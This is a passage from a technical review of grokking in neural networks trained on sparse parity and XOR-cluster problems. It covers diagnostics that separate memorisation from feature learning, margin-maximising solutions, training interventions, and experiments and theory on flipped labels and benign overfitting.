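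A run should train for at least 100,000 steps, the limit in both the 2022 and the 2023 experiments, before it is classed as memorised. That may still be too short near the boundary, where grokking takes longest. A better rule is to train apparently memorised runs for ten times as long as the slowest successful run at the same width, if that is more than 100,000 steps. If no run at that width succeeds, at least five runs should continue to 1,000,000 steps.

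The limit on training time should also increase in proportion when the weight decay or learning rate is reduced, because either change makes the weights shrink more slowly. Runs without weight decay have no time scale set by this shrinkage and belong in a separate category.

If a network has memorised its training data but not learned the parity after a million steps, the accurate description is "memorised after 1,000,000 steps", with the sample size, width and weight decay stated alongside. If a network with ten times as many units, or one trained on twice as many examples, learns the same parity under otherwise the same settings, then the memorisation resulted from the chosen resources and does not show that the architecture cannot learn the features.

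## Looking inside the network when test accuracy arrives late

A network that has only memorised its 1,000 parity examples and a network that is about to grok both score about 100% on the training set and about 50% on new strings. Their hidden layers differ, and several measurements can detect this while test accuracy is still flat. In a parity problem, the experimenter knows which bits are relevant and can compare each result with them.

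### The largest weight change

The simplest check, which needs only a copy of the starting weights, is to record at regular intervals the largest absolute difference between them and the current hidden weights. In 2022 Barak and colleagues showed that, while the loss is still flat, this number distinguishes a network learning a parity from one training on noise.

The largest change in any single weight works better than the total distance the weights have moved, because few weights matter. Suppose sampling errors have moved each of the 40,000 hidden weights in the default network by about 0.01, and the three relevant weights of one unit have also grown by 0.5 each. The total distance rises from 2.0 to 2.2, which is easy to miss, while the largest change rises from about 0.04 to 0.5.

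The natural control is a second run on the same inputs with random labels. If every batch is fresh, there is nothing to learn, so the weights only drift. If the training set is fixed, the network can memorise the random labels, which also moves its weights. Weight decay moves them too, since a weight that shrinks from 0.15 to zero has changed by 0.15.

On a fixed training set, it is better to look at where the weights change. One way is to rank the 40 input positions by the largest weight increase in any hidden unit. If the hidden layer has learned nothing about S, the top three positions have a 1 in 9,880 chance of being exactly the relevant ones.

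How far a network's weights have moved is a poor measure of how much it has learned. *Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026) repeated an experiment on five two-layer networks that differed in how strongly they learned features. Ranking the networks by weight change put some of them in the wrong order later in training.

### The smallest subnetwork that gives the same answers

Pruning shows which hidden units produce the predictions. In 2023 Merrill and colleagues used this procedure:

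1. Rank the hidden units by the length of their incoming weight vectors.
2. Remove all but the top-ranked units.
3. Find the smallest number of remaining units whose predictions match those of the full network on every input in a chosen set.

In 1,000-unit networks trained on the (40,3) problem from five random starts, the subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude at the same time as test accuracy jumped. It ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

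Merrill and colleagues traced the surviving units back through training. Until shortly before the jump, these units' weights were on average about as large as those of a random set of units. They then grew rapidly, while the weights of most other units shrank towards zero. The units that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly before the jump and then died out. After the small subnetwork took over, the other units alone reproduced the full network's predictions less well than before. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that computes the parity. They saw the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay and with k = 4.

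The dense subnetwork may do more than store examples. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic. Before the jump, test accuracy was near zero on division but higher on addition, where it matched the share of test sums that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. Parity has no such shortcut, so the dense subnetwork stays near chance on new strings.

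The subnetwork's size depends on details of the procedure. Merrill and colleagues measured agreement with the full network on only 100 test strings. A subnetwork that disagrees with the full network on 1% of all inputs would agree on all 100 strings about 37% of the time. With 8,192 strings, even a disagreement rate of 0.1% would almost certainly produce at least one disagreement.

Ranking units by the size of their weights can also make the subnetwork look much too large. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) pruned networks with 2,048 units per hidden layer that had learned modular addition and spread the computation widely. Removing the units with the smallest outgoing weights first left 1,692 units when test accuracy reached 95%. Removing whichever unit raised the training loss least, and repeating the comparison after each removal, left 171. This greedy method takes longer, but it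 still takes little compute on a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 examples.

### The four-unit solution that the runs did not find

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the sizes 6 and 8 reflect how the networks compute the parity. Three bits have eight possible settings, so a network can use eight hidden units, one to detect each setting. They also constructed a variation that needs only six units.

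The formula with four units, which uses only the sum X of the three relevant bits, is smaller still:

| X | Constant | 2·ReLU(X − 1) | −ReLU(X + 1) | −ReLU(−X − 1) | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The output zigzags, rising until X = −1, falling until X = 1 and then rising again. None of the five runs ended with four units, and Merrill and colleagues do not explain why.

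### Weights that maximise the margin

One possible explanation is that, among networks that classify every example correctly, weight decay favours those that reach the required margin with the smallest weights. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, worked out what such networks look like for parities when the activation is zᵏ.

The central step is short. Averaged over all inputs, the product of the label and a unit's output (w·x)ᵏ is k! times the product of the unit's k relevant weights. The margin can't exceed the average of label times output, so the best unit is the one with the largest such product for a given total weight. That unit has zero weight on every distractor and weights of equal size on the k relevant bits. For k = 3, it does about 49 times as well as a unit of the same length with equal weights on all 40 inputs. Four units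 with these weights are enough:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ = 24·x₁x₂x₃

A similar calculation works for ReLU units if weight decay also applies to the biases. A unit's weight product is the absolute value of its output weight times the length of the vector of its hidden weights and bias. Doubling the hidden weights and bias while halving the output weight changes neither the unit's output nor its weight product. When weight decay has balanced the layers optimally, the sum of all squared weights and biases is twice the sum of the units' weight products.

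Suppose the network's output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 on every input. Then the sum of label times output over the eight settings of the relevant bits is at least 8. No unit can contribute more to that sum than its cost, so the total cost is at least 8. A unit's contribution equals its cost only if its distractor weights are zero and its three relevant weights and bias are all the same size.

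| Network for k = 3 | Units | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues' formula with a constant | 4 | 9 |
| 1.5·ReLU(X − 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−X − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(X + 1) + 0.5·ReLU(1 − X) | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5·ReLU(X − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(X + 1) − 0.5·ReLU(−X − 1), plus detectors for the three settings with two −1s | 6 | 8 |
| One detector for each of the eight settings | 8 | 8 |
| Merrill and colleagues' six-unit construction, with its hidden weights of up to 10 | 6 | At least 53 |

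Weight decay therefore pushes weakly against the four-unit formula with a constant and strongly against the published six-unit construction. But it doesn't favour eight or six units over four, because the smallest achievable penalty is the same for all three sizes. It also doesn't favour small subnetworks over large ones, because replacing a unit with two copies that each contribute half its output leaves the penalty unchanged. The final size must depend on the starting weights and on how the units compete during training.

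According to the calculation, the three relevant weights and the bias in each surviving unit should have about the same size, and the distractor weights should be close to zero. This pattern is easy to check, and it is better evidence than the number of units that the network has learned the rule. However, the calculation covers the margin over all inputs. On a small training set, a network that exploits chance patterns in the distractors may have a larger margin, and then weight decay need not favour the rule.

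### The eigenfunctions of the NTK

On m training examples, the NTK is an m × m matrix, and each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every example. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the patterns that training fits fastest. An eigenvector extended to new inputs is called an eigenfunction.

The kernel's top eigenfunctions can be used as a check by computing the kernel at several points in training, extending these eigenfunctions to fresh strings, and correlating them with the parity of the relevant bits. The strings must be fresh because a network can align its kernel with the training labels by memorising them. With 8,192 strings, a correlation above about 0.03 for a single eigenfunction is unlikely to be chance.

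Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, tracked the kernel through grokking. While the network was overfitting, the kernel's eigenfunctions were not aligned with the relevant inputs. The top eigenfunctions came to focus on those inputs as test accuracy began its delayed rise.

Weight decay may explain why the kernel keeps changing after the network has fitted its data. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, analysed networks trained with a squared loss. Weight decay holds the outputs slightly below their targets, so some error always remains. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, as long as the kernel is roughly constant, the share of a label pattern that remains unfitted is

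2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and λ is the weight decay, suitably scaled. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 2λ is half fitted, and one with an eigenvalue 100 times larger is about 99% fitted. The largest relative errors are in the patterns that the current features represent worst. Those errors can then strengthen the kernel in exactly these directions, while weight decay weakens it in all directions.

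The theory predicts that the number of steps needed to generalise is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), which is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 for the default settings. Leon's unmodified networks, trained on the default problem with the same learning rate and weight decay, reached 100% training accuracy at epoch 70 and 100% test accuracy at epoch 137. An epoch is one pass through the training set, or 32 steps here, so the delay between the two was about 2,100 steps.

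That is only a rough match, because the theory does not cover the hinge loss or networks with biases. It also assumes, without proof, that the remaining error strengthens the kernel in the useful directions. Pracher and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on modular addition by training networks at 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They also point out that linear models with fixed features can grok on the same time scale, so we can't tell from the length of the delay whether a network has learned features. On the (40,3) problem with 1,000 examples, the limit on fixed features is better evidence of feature learning.

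### Probes on the hidden layer

A linear probe is a new output layer trained on top of a frozen hidden layer. If the probe does much better than the network itself, the hidden layer already contains useful information that the network's own output layer isn't using.

*Two Speeds of Learning* trained its probes on the network's own training examples. They ran for 200 passes with very strong weight decay, of 1.0, to discourage memorisation. The paper combined the probes with two other measurements of the hidden layer:

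- **Critical dimension.** Project the hidden activations onto a random set of directions and test whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions at which this succeeds half the time. A lower number means that the classes are better separated. The paper used 30 inputs per class. For two classes without any structure, that gives a critical dimension of about 30.
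- **Alignment with the labels.** Compute the similarity of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, and measure how well it matches whether the two inputs share a label. The difference between the alignment on training and on test inputs shows how far the output layer's updates favour the training examples.

The experimenter can generate unlimited fresh examples of a parity, which allows a sharper version of the probe. The experimenter freezes the hidden layer, trains the probe on 100,000 new strings and measures its squared error on others. With a frozen random layer of 1,000 units, this error is about 0.90 or more on average, so an error well below that shows that the hidden layer has learned something about S. Only the probe is trained and tested on the new strings, so they can't affect what the network has learned.

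### A late switch or steady improvement

These measurements bear on a disagreement about what happens before the jump. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking network first fits its training data as a lazy network would, with its initial features. It learns new features only later. They list three conditions:

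- the initial NTK is poorly aligned with the labels;
- the training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but too small for it to do so at once;
- the network starts out lazy.

Their main example is a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, to learn a quadratic function of one hidden direction in its input. At first its test loss was no better than that of kernel regression with the initial NTK, but then it fell far below. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay before this drop, and a small enough constant removed the delay. The same constant controlled grokking in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

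Their examples also show that grokking doesn't require weight decay. In both the quadratic task and a modular arithmetic task, the total size of the weights increased while the network grokked. Shrinking weights therefore can't explain the jump in test accuracy in these cases, although weight decay clearly affects grokking on parities.

Sparse parity fits the first two conditions well. With 1,000 examples, the initial kernel can learn at most about a tenth of a three-bit parity on average, and grokking occurs at intermediate sample sizes. It is still unclear whether the hidden layer stays fixed until test accuracy jumps.

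*Two Speeds of Learning* found that features start changing before test accuracy jumps. If they changed only at the jump, the critical dimension would stay near its starting value until then, but it fell gradually on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, in both two-layer networks and transformers. The share of the total fall that came before test accuracy began to rise was 20% to 80% when the dimension was measured on training inputs, and 5% to 50% when it was measured on test inputs.

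Over the same period, the output layer was biased towards the training examples. Alignment with the labels was higher on training inputs than on test inputs, and the gap was typically largest between training accuracy reaching 100% and the start of the jump in test accuracy. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. On this account, the hidden layer improves throughout, but the output layer fits the training examples before the hidden layer is good enough to support the rule.

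The test-input figures are more relevant, because a hidden layer can separate its training examples better just by memorising them. The share at the lower end, 5%, is close to what a late switch would produce. The results rule out a completely frozen hidden layer, but not one that changes very little before test accuracy jumps.

#### The sparse-parity runs

The paper's sparse-parity evidence is weaker than its general result suggests. The transformer grokked from only one of three random starts, so only one run supports the claim for transformers. The two-layer network grokked with 1,200 training examples. Its comparison run used 5,000 examples, a tenth of the initial output scale and ten times the effective learning rate, so we cannot tell which change removed the delay.

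For parity, the paper defines the start of the jump as the point where test accuracy reaches 60%. By then the hidden layer has already learned much of what it needs to solve the task. In the simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed, the relevant weights had grown tenfold by the time accuracy reached 66%. Their theory therefore predicts some improvement in the hidden layer before the jump.

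The printed description of the networks also has errors. The formula for the two-layer network has no hidden-layer biases, but a ReLU network without them can get at most 87.5% of three-bit parity labels right. If the network learned the parity fully, it must have had hidden biases. The appendix also describes a large output scale as a cause of feature learning in one place and of laziness in another. The second description agrees with Chizat and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and the paper's own settings, in which the larger scales produce grokking.

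In sparse parity, the relevant weights probably start growing early, slowly at first and then faster. Whether this growth looks sudden depends on the output scale and on what is measured. Merrill and colleagues saw no difference between the units that eventually dominated and the others until shortly before the jump in test accuracy, but they compared average weight sizes, which can hide growth in a unit's three relevant weights. Tracking those three weights, or running the fresh-data probe at each checkpoint, would show whether a given network follows this pattern.

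#### An MNIST example that came from the training recipe

Delayed generalisation doesn't always mean that a network has slowly found better features. *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examined a known example of grokking on MNIST, in which the starting weights are multiplied by 6 and the network trains on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Test accuracy eventually rises to about 80%.

Before the rise, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so training was making the hidden layer worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which means the output layer was overfitting. With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and these warning signs disappeared. The paper concludes that the delay was an artefact of the training recipe.

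The paper also notes that a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier, gets nearly 98% on MNIST. That accuracy is typical when training on all 60,000 images, so some of the shortfall at 80% comes from the smaller sample. The diagnosis rests mainly on the probe and the critical dimension. *Grokking Can Be Steered* found no delay in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, even with larger starting weights, which suggests that the effect depends on finer details of the training setup.

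The same test can be used in a parity experiment. If the probe gets worse during memorisation and recovers later, the scale of the starting weights and the learning rate are the first settings to adjust. If the probe improves steadily, the delay is more likely due to the difficulty of finding S.

### Interventions that speed up grokking

If the jump depends on a small subnetwork taking over, then training that favours small subnetworks should bring it forward. In August 2026, Leon tested seven mechanisms inspired by the brain, alone and in combination, on the default (40,3) problem. Each combination had 20 random starts. Two of the mechanisms accounted for most of the effect:

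- **Homeostasis** raises the threshold of a hidden unit that is active on too many inputs and lowers the threshold of one that is active on too few.
- **Structural plasticity** keeps only the largest 35% of the hidden weights in use, and updates the selection every 10 epochs.

| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch of 100% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis only | 69 |
| Structural plasticity only | 43 |
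| Both | 22 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All except structural plasticity | 53 |
| All except homeostasis | 35 |

With all seven mechanisms, training accuracy reached 100% at epoch 16, so the delay shrank from 67 epochs to 2. The network with only the two main mechanisms ended with about 7 active units on average, in line with the 6 to 8 that Merrill and colleagues found. The interventions seem to affect when the network reaches its small solution more than the size of that solution.

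Structural plasticity leaves each unit with 14 of the 40 inputs on average. Edelman and colleagues showed that units with fewer inputs get a clearer signal from a small sample, so the speed-up may come from better gradients as well as a smaller subnetwork. The epochs in the table are averaged over only the runs that reached 100%, and the test set again had 100 strings, so small differences between the rows mean little.

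On noisy XOR clusters, with 40,000 input dimensions, 200 training points and 5% wrong labels, the mechanisms helped in a different way, by letting the network generalise, though still after a long delay. The unmodified network fitted its training set after 994 steps but did not reach 90% test accuracy within 5,000. With all seven mechanisms, it fitted the training set after 219 steps and reached 100% test accuracy after 2,310.

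In the main XOR experiment, where every connection stayed active, only networks with homeostasis generalised. When Leon kept only 35% of the connections, all twelve combinations without homeostasis that he reran reached 90% test accuracy, and seven reached 100%. Sparse connections can therefore replace homeostasis on this problem, but they added little when combined with it. Networks with both reached 90% sooner than those with homeostasis alone in all 17 matched comparisons, but reached 100% later in 16 of them.

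### Spreading the solution over more units

A network can learn the rule without forming a small subnetwork. *Grokking Can Be Steered* rescaled the gradients of all hidden units to the same length without changing their directions. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks a unit with a small gradient faster than learning can grow it, so its weights shrink toward zero. With gradients of equal length, nearly all units survive.

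The paper measured the spread with the participation ratio. For r hidden units whose outgoing weight vectors have lengths a₁, …, aᵣ, it is

(a₁ + … + aᵣ)² / (r · (a₁² + … + aᵣ²))

This equals 1 if all units have outgoing weights of the same length, and 1/r if only one unit has any. On sparse parity with n = 20 and k = 3, the results over three random starts were:

| Training examples | Training rule | Participation ratio | Test accuracy |
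|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | Ordinary | 0.15 | 100% |
| About 2,000 | Equal gradients | 0.96 | 100% |
| About 300 | Ordinary | 0.08 | 100% |
| About 300 | Equal gradients | 0.89 | 98.8% |

In a layer of 256 units, the width of the paper's main network, the first two ratios correspond to about 38 and 246 equally strong units. The networks learned the same parity with very different numbers of units. This agrees with the margin calculation, in which splitting a unit into copies does not reduce the margin. The spread-out networks also kept more of their accuracy when the experimenters deleted units at random.

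These parity runs generalised without a delay, so they do not show whether equal gradients would change the timing of grokking. On modular addition, where the networks did grok, the ordinary solution became concentrated during the delay. The participation ratio fell from 0.997 when the network first fitted its training set to between 0.59 and 0.67 when test accuracy reached 95%. This matches the shrinking subnetworks that Merrill and colleagues saw on parity.

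A large subnetwork after training therefore does not indicate memorisation, and subnetwork sizes can be compared only between networks trained with the same rule. The weights on the relevant bits are a more reliable indicator, because a network that has learned the parity must use all three bits, whether it has 6 active units or 246.

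## Adding wrong labels to the training set

Large weights on the three relevant bits show that a network has found the parity, but not whether it has also memorised its training examples. With correct labels, the training score can't show this either, because the parity rule and memorisation give the same answer on every training input. Flipping a small share η of the training labels makes the two answers differ on the flipped examples, so the network's output on those examples shows whether it follows the rule or the memorised label.

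Before training starts, the experimenter picks the examples at random, reverses their labels once, and keeps a list of these examples. The test labels stay correct.

### What the flips do to the learner

Flipped labels make Gaussian elimination unreliable as a shortcut. It finds S from about n clean examples, but each flipped label makes one of its linear equations false. At n = 40 and η = 0.1, the chance that 40 equations are all true is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

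At this size, a solver can still find the answer by drawing 40 equations at random, solving them, checking the result against the remaining examples and starting again if they disagree. This takes about 70 attempts on average. The number of attempts grows exponentially with n, reaching about 1.4 billion at n = 200. Raising η to 0.4 increases it to about 750 million even at n = 40. Barak and colleagues note that, with even a very small amount of noise, learning sparse parities is believed to take a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Some cryptographic schemes rely on this presumed difficulty.

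Flips also weaken the gradient. Let ỹ be the true label, y the observed one and g(x) any function of the input, and let A be the average of ỹ·g(x). The two labels are equal with probability 1 − η and opposite with probability η, so

average of y·g(x) = (1 − η)·A − η·A = (1 − 2η)·A

At the start of training, each entry of a hidden unit's gradient is an average of this form, with g(x) = xᵢ·on(x). Wrong labels therefore multiply the difference between the entries for relevant bits and those for distractors by 1 − 2η. The sampling error does not shrink, because the labels are still +1 or −1, so restoring the original ratio of signal to error takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples.

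The last column below gives a rough minimum for the number of labels any learner needs on the (40,3) problem. This minimum is the 13.3 bits needed to identify one triple out of 9,880, divided by the information in one noisy label, which is 1 + η·log₂η + (1 − η)·log₂(1 − η) bits.

| Flipped share η | Gradient signal, 1 − 2η | Examples needed for the same signal | Fewest examples that could identify S |
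|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6× | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8× | 48 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25× | about 460 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500× | about 46,000 |

The appendix by Barak and colleagues gives a different factor. It sets the flip probability to ½ − ε, which makes the factor 1 − 2(½ − ε) = 2ε, but the printed formula has ε. A figure caption in the same appendix defines ε as one minus twice the flip probability, which would make the printed factor correct. But the caption also equates 49% flipped labels with ε = 0.01, which fits only the first definition. The error changes the signal by a factor of 2 and does not affect how the requirements scale with n and k.

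At η = 0.1, 1,000 noisy examples give the first gradient about as much signal as 640 clean ones. If a network learns the parity from 1,000 clean examples but not from 1,000 noisy ones, training it on 640 clean examples is a useful control. If it fails on those too, the likely cause is too little signal. If it succeeds, the wrong labels harm learning in some other way as well.

The limit on fixed features does not change, because it holds for any coefficients a kernel method might use, and therefore for any training labels.

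### How to read the scores

The four clear-cut outcomes with 1,000 training examples and 100 flipped labels are as follows. Training accuracy is the share of examples on which the network outputs the label in its training set, whether or not that label is correct.

| What the network has done | Training accuracy | On the 900 clean examples | On the 100 flipped examples | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
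| Learned the rule only | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Memorised only | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

Clean and flipped training examples need separate scores because the overall figure can mislead. If 100 of 1,000 training labels are flipped, a network that has learned only the rule has 90% training accuracy, and so does one that has stored 800 examples and guesses the rest. The first scores 100% on the clean examples and 0% on the flipped ones, while the second scores about 90% on both. The separate scores also show how much of the noise a network has fitted. A network with 100% on the clean examples and 40% on the flipped ones has learned to reproduce 40 of the 100 wrong labels.

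With clean labels, a network whose output equals the parity has zero hinge loss. With η = 0.1, the same network has a loss of 2 on every flipped example and an average loss of 0.2, and only memorisation can reduce this further. A network may therefore start in the first row of the table and drift towards the third. Weight decay acts against the drift, and the result depends on its strength and on the network's width, so experiments should record both scores throughout training.

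Whether networks learn the rule before they memorise wrong labels varies between problems. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) studied multilayer networks trained with 20% to 80% wrong labels. After five epochs the networks still predicted the true label for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. By epoch 200 they had memorised 96% to 98%. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and then declined. Measuring only at the last epoch would have missed the period in which these networks followed the rule.

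Liu and Lu found nearly the reverse in modular arithmetic, where the networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. This held for several optimisers and for a three-layer network on MNIST. They suggest that when every training step uses the whole training set, a mislabelled example can affect the gradient more than a correctly labelled one. On a small parity sample, where grokking is common, the safer guess is that memorisation comes first.

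#### Three ways to get the noise wrong

Some papers flip a share of the labels, while others replace a share with random ones, half of which are correct by chance in a two-class problem. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) notes that a share ε of random labels is equivalent to a flipped share of ε/2. A parity experiment with "20% random labels" therefore has a flipped share of η = 0.1. A network that has learned only the rule scores 50% on the randomly labelled examples, compared with 0% on flipped ones.

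The test labels may also be noisy. *TESLA* (2026), which tests a new kind of activation function, flips 5% to 30% of the labels in parity problems, using the same flip rate η in the training and test sets. A network that has learned the rule perfectly then scores only 1 − η on the test set. A network with accuracy c on clean test labels scores η + (1 − 2η)·c on noisy ones, so 82% at η = 0.1 corresponds to a clean accuracy of 90%.

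The third mistake, easy to make in code, is to flip labels at random as each batch loads, so that the same example can carry a wrong label in one epoch and a correct one in the next. A test of memorisation needs wrong labels that stay the same throughout training. Without them the network has no fixed wrong label to memorise, and the noise can even lower test error. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple classification problem in which the signal is weak and each input contains a lot of random background. Ordinary gradient descent reached an arbitrarily low training loss by memorising the backgrounds, and its test error stayed at 24% or more. Flipping a small random set of labels afresh at every step kept the training loss high but made the test error very small, because the changing flips stopped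 the memorisation of backgrounds from growing while the learned signal kept growing.

### Noisy parities on fresh data

Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 ReLU units on the (50,3) problem with flipped labels. They tried various batch sizes, with five random starts in each setting, and measured accuracy against the true parity. The networks learned the parity even when 49% of the labels were wrong, although small batches and high noise made training much longer. With the learning rate held at 0.1, some runs did not settle at 100% accuracy.

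Gaussian elimination can't explain these runs. With 51% of labels correct, a solver would need about 400 trillion attempts to draw 50 correct equations. The runs fit the Fourier gap account better, because the noise multiplies every gap by 1 − 2η but leaves the relevant bits ahead of the distractors.

However, every batch in these runs was new, so each wrong label appeared only once and memorising it had no benefit. The runs show that gradient descent can find a weak signal under heavy noise, but not whether a network that sees the same 100 wrong labels thousands of times will fit them, or how fitting them would affect its predictions on other inputs. The best theory on that question concerns XOR clusters.

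### Fitting every wrong label and still learning the rule

In benign overfitting, the "both" row of the table, a network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts nearly as well as possible on new inputs. In 2023, Xu and colleagues analysed training almost step by step to prove that this can happen on XOR clusters.

The four cluster centres are ±μ₁ for one class and ±μ₂ for the other, all of length ‖μ‖. The Gaussian noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The network has r ReLU units without biases. Gradient descent uses all m examples at every step, without weight decay, and trains only the hidden weights. The output weights keep their random starting values of ±1/√r.

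The two main assumptions, for a large constant C, are

‖μ‖² ≥ C·m^0.51·√n and n ≥ C·m²·‖μ‖²

The first requires a strong enough signal, and the second requires so many dimensions that the training points are almost perpendicular to one another. The theorem also requires a small η, a small learning rate and starting weights that are tiny compared with the first update.

Together, these extreme conditions imply that n is larger than m⁵, which for 200 training examples means more than 300 billion dimensions. The experiments by Xu and colleagues used 200 examples, 40,000 dimensions, 1,000 units and η = 0.05, with centres of length about 35. These settings meet neither main assumption, even with C = 1, but the networks behaved as the theorem predicts, so the phenomenon also occurs well outside the conditions the proof covers.

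#### After one step

Because the starting weights are tiny, a unit's weights after one step are almost entirely its first update. That update is a sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training points that activated the unit, multiplied by its output weight. Half of the output weights are positive and half negative, and since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), the bends in the ReLU functions cancel across a wide layer. The network's output is then approximately a constant times

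(y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ) · x

This is a linear function of the input, and it fits the training set. When x is the training point xᵢ, the sum contains the term yᵢ·‖xᵢ‖², which is about 41,000·yᵢ in the experiment. The other 199 points typically contribute about 13,000 in total, with either sign, because they are nearly perpendicular to xᵢ. The sum therefore almost always has the same sign as yᵢ, whether that label is right or wrong.

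The same function gives x and −x opposite signs, but in XOR data these two points have the same label, so it classifies exactly one of them correctly. Its accuracy is therefore close to 50% on clean test data, although it is 100% on the training set.

#### How the units turn towards the centres

Over the next steps, the units with positive output weights turn towards +μ₁ or −μ₁, and those with negative output weights turn towards +μ₂ or −μ₂. A positive unit may, by chance, start out active on slightly more points from the +μ₁ cluster than from the −μ₁ cluster.

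- Active points from the +μ₁ cluster mostly have label +1, so they push the unit's weights towards +μ₁.
- Active points from the −μ₁ cluster also have label +1 and push towards −μ₁, but there are fewer of them.
- After a net push towards +μ₁, the unit is active on more points from that cluster and fewer from the opposite one, so the next push is stronger.

Points from the +μ₂ cluster have label −1 and push the same unit away from +μ₂. If the unit then turns towards −μ₂, the points there activate it and push it back, so its component along μ₂ stays small. Xu and colleagues prove that the average component along the correct centre grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the components along the wrong centres grow more slowly by a factor of about √(log m / m). Flipped labels push in the wrong direction, but there are too few of them to reverse the result.

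The wrong labels stay fitted because each training point also leaves a trace of its own noise in the weights. On that same point, the trace contributes an amount proportional to n. The cluster it belongs to contributes at most about m·‖μ‖², which the second assumption keeps much smaller. On a new point the traces overlap only by chance and add up to about √(m·n). The signal beats this when m·‖μ‖² is much larger than √(m·n), or

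m·‖μ‖⁴ / n much larger than 1

In the experiment this ratio is about 7,800.

According to the theorem, the network fits every training label from step 1 to step √m, and its clean test error is close to zero from about step C·m^0.01. For 200 examples, √m is only 14 steps. The √m limit comes from the proof, which works only while every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient. After longer training, the flipped examples might gain more influence than the rest, and Xu and colleagues leave open what happens then.

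### Stronger and weaker signals

The same clusters give a different result when the signal is stronger. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Random Feature Amplification*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the rule without fitting the wrong labels. In their setting, a point's noise vector is shorter than its cluster centre, whereas in the experiment by Xu and colleagues it is almost six times as long as the centre.

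At the start, most units have a correlation of only about 1/√n with one of the centres. One large gradient step raises this to a constant that does not depend on n. Training then continues for a small fixed number of steps, during which the useful units grow and lose their overlap with the other class's centres. The trained network behaves like

|μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|

which four ReLU units can compute. It gives the true label on every training example, so it gets every clean one right and every flipped one "wrong". This is the "rule only" row. The proof allows an adversary to choose which labels to corrupt, but it depends on stopping early.

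Frei and colleagues also trained networks of 400 units past the stopping point, with 15% of labels flipped. When the training set was much larger than the number of dimensions, test accuracy fell once the network began to fit the wrong labels. When there were many more dimensions than examples, test accuracy stayed at 85%, the best possible score when 15% of the test labels are wrong.

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, found where benign overfitting ends. Each of their inputs has two patches of n numbers. One patch holds one of four cluster centres and the other holds only noise, of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches, and training continues until the loss on the noisy labels is as small as desired. Then, up to constants:

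- if m·‖μ‖⁴ is large compared with σ⁴·n, the error on noisy test labels is close to η, the lowest possible;
- if m·‖μ‖⁴ is small compared with σ⁴·n, the error exceeds η by at least a constant amount.

With σ = 1, this is the same ratio that determines whether the signal exceeds the stored noise in the proof by Xu and colleagues. If the centres are half as long, the network needs 16 times as many examples. The training loss goes to zero on both sides of the boundary, so test labels are needed to tell which side a network is on. Meng and colleagues also note that the boundary is the same as for ordinary logistic regression on two clusters that a straight line can separate. On this kind of data, the XOR structure increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

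| Result | Noise compared with the signal | Length of training | Wrong training labels | Predictions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Noise vector shorter than the centres | A fixed number of steps | Not fitted | Nearly perfect |
| Xu and colleagues | Noise vector much longer | At most √m steps | Fitted from the first step | At chance after one step, nearly perfect later |
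| Meng and colleagues | Noise vector much longer | Until the training loss is very small | Fitted | Nearly perfect or clearly worse, depending on m·‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴·n) |

### From clusters to uniform bits

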